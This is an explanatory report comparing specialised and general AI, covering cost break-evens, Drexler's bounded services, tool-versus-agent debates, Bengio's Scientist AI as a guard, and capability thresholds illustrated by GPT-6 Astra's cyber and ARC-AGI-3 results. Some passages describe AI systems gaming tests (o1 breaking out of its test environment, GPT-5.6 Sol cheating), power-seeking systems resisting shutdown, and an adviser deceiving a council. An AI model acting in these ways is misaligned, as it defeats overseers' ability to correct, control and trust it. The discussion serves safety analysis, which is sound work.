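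Specialised models do better on narrower questions. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's MedGemma, a fairly small medical model, outperformed nearly all the general models at choosing the exact disorder from a long list. But it scored 82% at writing a plan for managing a patient, compared with 96% for the best general models. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that medical image models often did better on the types of image they had been trained on, while general models did better on rare types. Some evidence also favours broader specialists. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes a study with 804 participants, including financial analysts and regulators, in which finance models gave more useful answers than general ones. The study covered 11 models, all older than those in the 2026 tests.

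The strongest case for small models comes from repetitive jobs whose answers have a fixed format. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested a legal model that extracts details such as dates and parties from contracts. On 24 public contracts, it competed directly with five leading general models and cost 78% to 97% less. Although the sample is small and the researchers work for the company that built the model, law firms do pay people to do this task.

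A specialised model's saving can be large as a percentage but small in dollars. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of its small medical system at $0.0072 a case, against $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would save between $38 and $56 a year, though the paper calls the difference "material" for a hospital of that size. The saving would barely pay for an hour of an engineer's time, and one wrong diagnosis would cost far more.

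The cheapest alternative to a specialised model is often a general model. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested models on 220 investment-research questions written by experts and measured cost as well as quality. Kimi K3, a general model that anyone can download, scored 46.4%, nearly as high as the leading models, at less than a quarter of their price. A company that finds a leading model too expensive can switch to Kimi K3 or a similar model in an afternoon, without training anything.

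Most of these tests still don't closely resemble a day's work. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other test of that name, sets 25 financial modelling tasks that each take a skilled person more than 18 hours. A fair test of "the same practical value" would give tasks like these to a general model and a specialised one, then measure how much work it takes to correct the output of each.

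### Domain-specific superintelligence

Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton (2026) think specialised models have so far been trained in the wrong way. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, they propose replacing the pursuit of ever-larger general models with domain-specific superintelligence (DSS), meaning small models that each exceed experts in one field. They worry about the energy large models use, most of which now goes into answering queries rather than training.

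They argue that language models reason deeply only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the rules are already written down. Extra medical text teaches a model the vocabulary and facts of medicine, but not how to combine them. This would explain why fine-tuned finance models do so badly. They propose writing down the structure of a field first, for example as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things.

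Suppose a graph of medicines links the antibiotic clarithromycin to an enzyme it blocks, CYP3A4, and links CYP3A4 to a cholesterol drug it breaks down, simvastatin. A program can follow both links to write a practice question about what may happen if a patient on simvastatin starts taking clarithromycin. The answer is that simvastatin may build up in the blood, and the path through the graph supplies the reasoning. Longer paths give harder questions, and a small model trained on very many of these should learn to combine facts. Because each answer comes from the graph, the training doesn't depend on unverified answers from another language model.

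The method depends on the graph being complete and correct. If the link between clarithromycin and the enzyme is missing, the program will never write the question, and if a link is wrong, the program will write thousands of wrong answers. Somebody also has to add new drugs and correct old entries, so knowledge graphs could bring back part of the maintenance problem that DEC had with XCON's rules. The trained model may still generalise beyond its graph in a way that XCON never could.

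Belova and colleagues propose combining these specialists into "societies". A small general model, the orchestrator, would split up each request and send the parts to the right specialists. Asked to evaluate a new medicine, it might send the chemistry to a biochemistry model and the regulations to a legal one, and the two would then reconcile their findings. Only the models needed for the request would run, perhaps on a phone. If the law changed, engineers could replace the legal model without changing the others.

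The orchestrator has to detect when one model's output changes the question another model must answer. Suppose the biochemistry model's output indicates that patients need double the planned dose, but the legal model has checked the rules only for the original dose. A human project manager would probably notice the problem because she knows a little about both subjects. A small orchestrator may lack the general knowledge to detect it, and adding that knowledge would make it more like the large models it is supposed to replace.

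The evidence for DSS supports its parts better than the whole. Belova and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which reasoned well with the help of a formal language for geometry, but geometry has complete and exact rules that medicine lacks. They also cite studies in which small models trained on carefully chosen text outperformed models trained on far more text of lower quality, and controlled experiments in which networks made of separate modules learned from few examples, provided the modules matched the structure of the task. They propose ways of testing the scheme in medicine, engineering and education. The most informative test would compare a society of specialists with a leading general model on requests that cross several fields, at the same total cost.

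Belova and colleagues reject the usual design for AGI, a single giant model, more than the goal itself. They expect to approach "the breadth of AGI" by adding more specialists and improving the orchestrator, and they think this makes a giant model unnecessary. If their society of specialists could do most of what skilled adults can do, including learn new skills, it would meet the definition of AGI from Morris and colleagues, which doesn't depend on how many models a system contains.

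### The volume at which a specialist pays

Small models are much cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three AI agent programs make to large models.

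But a specialist brings costs of its own. Somebody has to collect examples, train the model, test it and repeat much of this when the work changes. The developer of a general model spreads its costs over millions of customers, and each customer pays only for use. Here is an invented example. An insurer wants to sort incoming letters. A general model costs 5 cents a letter and a specialist 1 cent. Building the specialist costs $60,000, it lasts three years, and upkeep costs $30,000 a year, so its fixed cost is $50,000 a year. The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the saving per letter:

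N = $50,000 / ($0.05 − $0.01) = 1,250,000 letters a year

| Letters a year | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $1,000 | $50,200 |
| 1,250,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| 5,000,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

The break-even volume is sensitive to small changes in price and error rate. If the general model's price drops to 3 cents, the volume doubles to 2.5 million letters. Suppose instead that the price stays the same and each mistake costs $20 to correct. If the specialist makes one more mistake per thousand letters than the general model, that adds 2 cents a letter and also raises the break-even volume to 2.5 million. With two more mistakes per thousand, the specialist never becomes cheaper. With one fewer, it becomes cheaper at about 830,000 letters.

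Now suppose the insurer handles 100 kinds of form, with 20,000 of each a year, instead of one large stream of letters. A general model would process all two million forms for $100,000, while a hundred specialised models would cost about $5 million.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a real case in which a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters assesses 10,000 transcripts a day on hardware that costs $134 a day, saving $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o. These figures imply that GPT-4o costs about 2.5 cents a transcript. The hardware costs the same however many transcripts it processes, so GPT-4o would be cheaper below roughly 5,400 transcripts a day, even without counting engineers' pay.

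The same system shows why specialists are easier to check. It has to choose from fixed labels, so its builders could compare every label with the right one. They found that on one question it had labelled all 53 test cases as passes, which still made it right 90.6% of the time. Such a bias would be much harder to see in a long written report from a general model. A company can also run a small model on its own computers, keep its data private and decide when to update the model. Some researchers also value bounded systems for safety reasons.

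### Does most of the value come from breadth?

Break-even volumes matter for the whole debate because, while some tasks recur millions of times, a great many are like the insurer's forms, each too rare to justify its own system. Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation of ordinary work rather than from research and development. If that is right, AlphaFold is a poor guide to where most of the value lies, and supporters of narrow AI have been drawing attention to the smaller share of it.

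The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* argues that AGI makes sense as a product, though it largely agrees with the philosopher Shannon Vallor's criticism of the science. Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The post compares AGI to a word processor. "Processing words" isn't one scientific ability either, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed secretarial work without covering every part of it. AGI would similarly be a package that covers enough mental tasks for employers to buy it instead of hiring people.

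The argument for breadth probably undervalues research. A new antibiotic is worth far more to patients than the wages of the chemists who found it, and one discovery can create work for a whole industry. A narrow system that speeds up discoveries could therefore matter more than its share of today's economy suggests. Belova and colleagues would also deny that broad value requires a single broad model, since a large enough set of specialised models could handle the same range of tasks.

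Whether such a library is affordable depends mostly on the fixed cost of each specialist, which may be falling. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of hospital paperwork, training on 100 examples raised a general model's success rate by 23 percentage points, but only to 40%, and the test set had only 35 tasks. If general models could collect the examples, train the specialists and check them, the insurer's fixed cost might drop from $50,000 a year to $2,000. The break-even volume would then be 50,000 letters, still well above the 20,000 the insurer receives of each form. Even where these cheaper specialists saved money, the insurer would still depend on a general model to build them.

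## AI as bounded services: narrower designs proposed for safety

A specialised system may be a better choice than a cheaper general one if the general one could do serious harm. Several researchers have proposed limited designs for this reason. They worry mainly about a machine that pursues the wrong goal and is capable enough to prevent people from stopping it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes AI systems with three properties: they have advanced capability, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans towards an objective; and they have strategic awareness, an accurate picture of what they would gain by getting and keeping power over people. Such a system might resist being switched off, because that would stop it from reaching its objective. Carlsmith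 contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. He put the chance that such systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022.

Carlsmith sorts the ways of preventing this into controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. Specialisation controls capabilities. For example, a program that can only predict protein structures can't persuade a guard to open a door. Other designs keep broad capabilities but remove planning.

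### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people could get everything useful they expect from AGI without building it. He proposes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a defined task, delivers the result and stops. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) compares the idea with ordinary machinery. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Similarly, a service that could run a brilliant presidential campaign might be no help in designing a rocket.

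A service can draw on broad knowledge and still have a bounded task. Drexler's main example is translation. A program that translates a book about volcanoes will do better with knowledge of geology, and it may also need some history and psychology. But its task is still to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is finished. Money or political influence wouldn't improve the translation. Drexler expects competition to reinforce the limit, since a system that also works on anything else will be slower and more expensive. He compares this to the trade-off between speed and passenger capacity in vehicles.

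A fixed set of services could not take on new kinds of work, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. AI development already consists of separate tasks, such as writing training algorithms, searching for better network designs, designing chips and testing finished products. None of them requires a system that can do all the others. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and progress could become extremely fast. The older picture of such an "intelligence explosion" has one agent that keeps rewriting itself, while Drexler describes stable systems that build other stable systems, each of which people can test before release.

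This works only if learning is separate from doing the job. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, a single car might drive for decades before encountering a horse on a motorway. A company that pools the experience of a thousand cars gathers the same amount in a thousandth of the time. It trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car, so the cars don't have to learn on the road. Hendrycks and colleagues count GPT-5's inability to store new memories as a gap in its intelligence. In Drexler's scheme, it would be a useful safeguard, because a program that can't change after testing is less likely to behave unexpectedly.

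### Planning a bus network

Drexler describes steps AI services could follow to produce an engineering design, and a city could use much the same steps to plan its buses. Suppose the city can spend up to $24 million a year and must choose a new bus network by June.

A conversational service asks officials what they want, and another turns their answers into a precise specification and asks about anything they left out, such as whether school routes may change. A model of what people tend to approve of also flags likely objections. It might predict that residents will be furious if the hospital loses its stop, even if no official has mentioned the hospital.

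A design service then generates thousands of possible networks, and a separate service simulates a week of journeys on each one. Critics from a rival company look for mistakes, such as a timetable that gives drivers no breaks. The city allows 48 hours of computing for all this, after which the services return the best networks they have found and stop. Suppose four networks reach the final comparison.

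| Network | Average journey | Cost per year | Homes far from a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 minutes | $20 million | 4,000 |
| B | 27 minutes | $20 million | 9,000 |
| C | 29 minutes | $24 million | 2,000 |
| D | 32 minutes | $21 million | 5,000 |

Network D is worse than A in every column, so the services drop it. None of the other three is better than another in every column. To choose among them, a machine would need a rule for weighing minutes, dollars and an eighty-year-old's walk to the bus stop against one another. People disagree about that, so the services present all three and the council votes. After the new network opens, another service compares passenger numbers with the forecast, and the developers use the results to improve their products.

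The council, rather than any of these services, has the goal of keeping the city's buses running well for years to come, and it uses the services when it needs them.

An adviser can still manipulate its client, and Drexler's answer is to change what developers reward. Let p be the probability that the council adopts a plan and v the benefit if it does. An adviser trained to bring about results would try to maximise

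p × v

If network C would save passengers 100,000 hours a year and an honest description gives it a 40% chance of adoption, the adviser's score is 0.4 × 100,000 = 40,000. Hiding the closure of a popular route raises the chance to 90% and the score to 90,000, so the adviser has an incentive to deceive. If the developers score the adviser on v alone, it gets 100,000 either way and gains nothing by hiding the closure.

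Drexler admits that competition could undo this. If developers succeed by selling advice that clients like, p becomes part of the score again. The method also depends on the estimate of v. A search through thousands of networks tends to select those whose benefits the simulator overestimates, so the critics would need their own simulator.

### Would agents outcompete services?

Holden Karnofsky, an influential funder of AI safety research, drew an early distinction between tools and agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool displays that action, as Google Maps displays a route the driver is free to ignore, while an agent carries it out. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are more profitable and more intelligent.

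The argument about profit starts from the time people take to check a machine's work. Suppose they account for a share h of the time a process takes, and engineers make the rest of it s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If human review accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to act, h is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine can only double the firm's speed. This limit doesn't apply to a rival that stops using human reviewers.

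Reviewers may also stop being useful. Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now do little more than prepare the openings.

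Drexler replies that speed matters only for some decisions. He expects people to give machines control of missile defence and rapid trading. He thinks they will keep control of strategic decisions, because mistakes there are more serious, there is time to think, and a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

This argument is convincing for the bus network. The buses will run for years, so the council gains little by voting a month sooner. Chess is also a poor guide here, because everyone agrees on who won a game but not on how far an old woman should have to walk to a bus stop. But the same city has to divert forty buses when a lorry blocks a bridge, and a dispatcher who must approve each diversion will delay them all. A lot of office work is more like the dispatcher's job than the council's. It consists of many small decisions, and having a person check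 each one would cost more than most of the mistakes.

On intelligence, Branwen argues that an agent can choose what to learn from, how long to think and which outside sources to consult. He adds that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it could always decline to act. This second argument compares only the best performance each could achieve, and doesn't show that a real agent will decline to act when it should.

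Language models provide some evidence for each side. Reviewing his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler observes that the models learned an enormous amount from text without acting at all. But a coding assistant that can run its own programs does better than one that can only suggest code, as Branwen would expect.

Companies have chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and demand from users. Drexler concedes in his review that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. But he still knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than a group of task-focused ones.

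The concession is smaller than it sounds, because Drexler's services always included some agents. An agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program and then stops is a service in his sense. He objects to agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals in the world. Unfortunately, some buyers will want such agents. An investor who wants software to make as much money as it can, indefinitely, would have little use for a bounded service such as a bus planner. Drexler counts money-maximising agents among the hardest problems for his proposal.

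### Jobs that are hard to divide

Some jobs offer few past examples from which to train a service. Slate Star Codex mentions planning a defence against a nuclear attack, where people would have to rely on common sense picked up from thousands of other subjects. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a chief executive's hiring, strategy and speeches all depend on the company's whole situation, and that there is far too little data to train a separate system for each. He expected AI that had learned general skills elsewhere to do such work.

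Drexler accepts that some tasks need a system with broad knowledge that can learn quickly. He says such a system would still provide a service, since it could answer a question and stop. That may be true, but this definition of "service" also covers a general-purpose model, so the proposal no longer supports narrow AI.

In his later review, Drexler more or less accepts this. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but then a single language model turned out to be able to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers now often make a service by giving a general model a limited role, as with the clinical system Doctorina. Drexler now thinks general ability makes it easier to produce specialists.

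Hard jobs do not always require general intelligence. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. The same may prove true of some jobs that now seem to need broad capabilities.

### Services that add up to an agent

The bus services could behave very differently if the city connected them in another way. Suppose a monitoring service starts a new round of planning whenever passenger numbers fall. The highest-scoring plan goes straight to a service that buys vehicles and changes timetables, and nobody sets an end date. Each service still does one defined task, but together they work to increase passenger numbers indefinitely. If one of them can also send messages to voters, the highest-scoring plan may include a campaign for higher parking charges.

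Drexler argues that a set of services need not act as a single agent. Providers can compete, and developers can reward critics for finding faults in the designers' work. A program that never changes and keeps no record of earlier interactions can't easily collude with another. But he accepts that some combinations could behave like agents without anyone intending it, that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and that the problem needs more study.

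He is right that services needn't form an agent, but the example suggests that inspecting them one at a time won't show whether they have formed one. An inspector would need to know which services can start others, which can spend money, and what stops the process. The same applies to the "societies" of domain-specific superintelligences proposed by Belova and colleagues.

A planning service might itself recommend the dangerous connection. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and it is very capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The council could forbid such plans in the specification, but only if someone anticipated them. Otherwise, it would have to notice the problem when the plan arrived, perhaps described as an efficiency measure.

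### Three later designs

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) proposes restricting the tasks that a system offers to outsiders. It calls a system general if users can ask it to do many different things. By this definition, a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it only recommends videos, just as a company with accountants and sales staff is specialised if it only makes lifts.

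El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several arguments against specialisation. Narrow, repetitive work makes people bored and ill, but it doesn't harm software. Companies can gain by combining many products, but their customers then depend on one supplier. They cite a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, where close links between services may have endangered customers who used only a few of them.

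Stein's paradox, a theorem in statistics, is the hardest argument for advocates of narrower designs to answer. It shows that when three or more separate quantities are estimated from noisy data, some method that uses all the data together will have a smaller total error on average than estimating each quantity from its own data, even if the quantities are as unrelated as rainfall, bus fares and the weight of a parcel. This seems to favour systems that learn from everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to use. If someone plants false data about parcels, a pooled method can spread the damage to the other estimates. They could add that the theorem concerns total error, so pooling may make an individual estimate worse, which gives someone who cares only about bus fares less reason to do it.

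El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want AI developers to work like safety engineers, who state precisely what a system must do and then check that it does it. A program can check every timetable against the rule "No driver works more than four hours without a break", but not against "The network must be fair". For systems that nobody can fully specify, they want precise rules about who governs them. The council's vote on the three networks is a simple example. They also complain that Europe's AI Act is stricter with some specialised models than with general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

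Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took almost the opposite approach with several colleagues in February 2025. Their "Scientist AI" could cover any subject but would have no goals and take no actions. One part would propose theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

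One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 0.1% and an agent wants to shut off power to a bus depot, an estimate of 3% would stop it. But a user could also ask the Scientist AI which action is most likely to make him rich, have another program carry it out, and repeat the process. The Scientist AI would then be the most important part of an agent, even though it has no goals itself. The design's safety therefore depends on controlling who can use the answers and for what.

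Microsoft's AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman, announced in November 2025 that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence". The company said it wanted systems that far outperform people on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, with limits on their autonomy. This is a statement of aims more than a technical design. One of Microsoft's examples, a personal AI companion, seems hard to confine to one domain because it would help people with their work, studies and private lives.

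| Design | What it restricts | What can remain broad |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | The goal, time and resources of each task | Knowledge, and the range of all the services together |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues' specialised systems | The tasks users can request | Size and internal complexity |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Knowledge and subjects |
| Humanist superintelligence | Domain and autonomy | Skill within the domain |

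The designs protect against different risks, because the range of subjects a system covers is separate from how much it acts on its own. A Scientist AI that answered questions on every subject would have a broad range but take no actions. A program that only trades shares has a narrow task, but it makes thousands of trades before anyone can notice.

### Does narrowness make a system safe?

A specialised system could still be the kind of machine that Carlsmith fears. His definition of advanced capability requires a system to excel only at *some* tasks that bring power. A system that was superb at persuasion and mediocre at everything else could qualify if it also made plans and understood what it could gain from power, but a protein-folding program couldn't. The choice of domain therefore matters at least as much as the number of domains.

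Narrow systems can also do harm without seeking power. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up huge losses before staff could work out what was wrong. He also describes a program that sorts chemicals into useful and useless drugs. If such a program learned to recognise toxic compounds so that chemists could avoid them, a poisoner could use the same program, working correctly, to find them.

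A bounded service can cause harm by doing its job well. According to Drexler, the chatbot XiaoIce's training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships and making conversations as long as possible. A lonely user might have been better off going out. Slate Star Codex reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a related worry, that AI will be better at aims that are easy to measure, such as clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's readers something of value. Specialisation could make this worse, because it encourages developers to pick one measurable aim for each system.

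How a developer makes a system narrow also matters. AlphaFold cannot send an email, so no failure of judgement could lead it to send one. A general model used as a bus planner still has all its knowledge of computer security and persuasion, and only its training and instructions keep it in that role. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. Both models had bounded tasks but departed from the expected way of doing them.

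A developer can add firmer limits by restricting what the model can access. The bus planner needs maps and passenger records, but it doesn't need an internet connection or the password to the city's purchasing system. These limits work on both broad and narrow models, as long as the model can't find a way around them. For many jobs they would be much cheaper than training a narrow model from scratch, and the planner would keep its useful knowledge of schools, hospitals and football crowds.

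Buyers will often prefer AI systems with fewer limits. An insurer that handles a hundred kinds of form saves a lot of money by using one general model, and a city saves staff time by letting an agent order the buses it recommends. The buyer gets these savings immediately, while much of the risk falls on other people. Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to be weakest where the possible harm is greatest, which is one reason some people want governments to set capability thresholds or ban general systems altogether.

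Drexler expected someone to build a general, self-modifying agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped powerful services would exist first and that people could use them to detect and contain such an agent. That hope was reasonable while services looked much easier to build than general agents. Now that developers make both from the same language models, defenders may have little or no head start.

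## GPT-6 Astra: should safety work watch for AGI or for specific capabilities?

Anyone who wants to restrict dangerous AI has to choose what triggers the restriction, which could be general ability at or above the human level, a single dangerous skill, or the way people use a system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because two organisations assessed it for different things in the first days of September 2026. OpenAI assessed its cybersecurity capability and put it at the company's highest danger level for that skill. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC puzzles, tested how well Astra handles unfamiliar problems and declined to call it AGI.

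### How OpenAI reached its verdict

A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Building codes similarly require sprinklers in buildings above a certain height, regardless of who lives there.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a way to break in through a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal, such as getting into a bank's payment system.

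On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

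Human experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that started when the browser opened a single file, escaped the sandbox meant to contain such code, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

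According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan a release, and calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In response to the verdict, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

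Nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI, because testers could check directly whether an attack escaped a browser's sandbox. The threshold is less exact than that check. OpenAI describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system, and it doesn't explain how many systems count as "many". It also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. Its verdict was the less convenient one for its business, which makes the finding more believable. But a company can change its own rules, and Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

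### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's set-up, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software compresses the older parts of a long session. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard set-up.

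News reports often compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. The Next Web admits its launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". To measure human efficiency, it tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they needed on each level. With its fuller memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

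ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack, so success at them doesn't show that a system can learn "any skill". When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up, where Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum.

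If a law required laboratories to stop at AGI, they could argue for months about which of the two scores to use. Cybersecurity results also depend on the set-up, but the choice is easier because a safety assessor should use the set-up that brings out the most ability, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI's verdict refers to what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

### The case for specific thresholds

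In February 2026, Bengio argued that jagged capabilities make the idea of an "AGI moment" meaningless. If a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, its abilities may never all pass the human level at the same time. Some could become dangerous long before the weakest ones catch up. For example, a model that lacks long-term memory, as GPT-5 does, could still write a harmful program in an afternoon.

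A safety rule that applied only to AGI would have let OpenAI sell GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, without the protections built for Astra. Terra operates desktop software, and OpenAI suggests using it to read invoices and enter the details into accounting programs. Help Net Security reports that it costs half as much as the model it replaces and fails about half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming. Few people would call it AGI, but OpenAI says it meets the Critical threshold, as Astra does, so it has the same protections.

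Specific thresholds also help developers choose suitable safeguards. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, watches accounts that look risky and gives trusted defenders more access. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make such weapons. A separate threshold makes sense because a software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can recall a biological virus that has started to spread. A reasonable developer might therefore accept more hacking ability than biological ability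 in a public model.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the danger first. Terra is meant for clerical work, and its hacking ability is another result of making general models better. The next unexpected ability may not be on any list of dangers to watch for.

### The case for watching general capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques in modern AI only draw out abilities that a model has already acquired through a much simpler process, learning to predict a very large collection of data. He wants companies to track how well their models predict and to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor the models better.

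The measure he proposes is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before, one token at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69. Their average is about −0.92, and dropping the minus sign gives a score of 0.92. A perfect predictor would give every token 100% and score 0. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear.

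| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 reasons usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model begins to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that scores 0.99 gives the right token a probability of about 37% on average, and one that scores 0.70 gives it about 50%. Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear in the next range of scores, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of thresholds.

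Breadth may also be dangerous because skills combine. An agent might be moderately good at hacking, persuasion and managing money, but below the threshold for each. Even if it couldn't break into a hospital's network from outside, it could send an administrator a convincing email, exploit a modest software flaw once he opened the attachment, and pay for extra computers with money it stole. Testers who measured each skill separately might have judged the agent safe. Testers can reduce this problem by setting whole missions instead of isolated exercises, as the second condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold does for cyberattacks. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of skills.

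The third concern is control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a system that fully shares its developers' aims could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A town council has a milder version of this problem when it approves an engineer's design that no councillor can follow, but it can ask a second engineer to check the design, and no equivalent expert would exist for a superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve.

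InfoCom adds that Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is when a model learns to predict text, so delaying it slows general progress rather than progress on any single skill. Both companies now seem to think their specific thresholds aren't enough.

### What a general score leaves out

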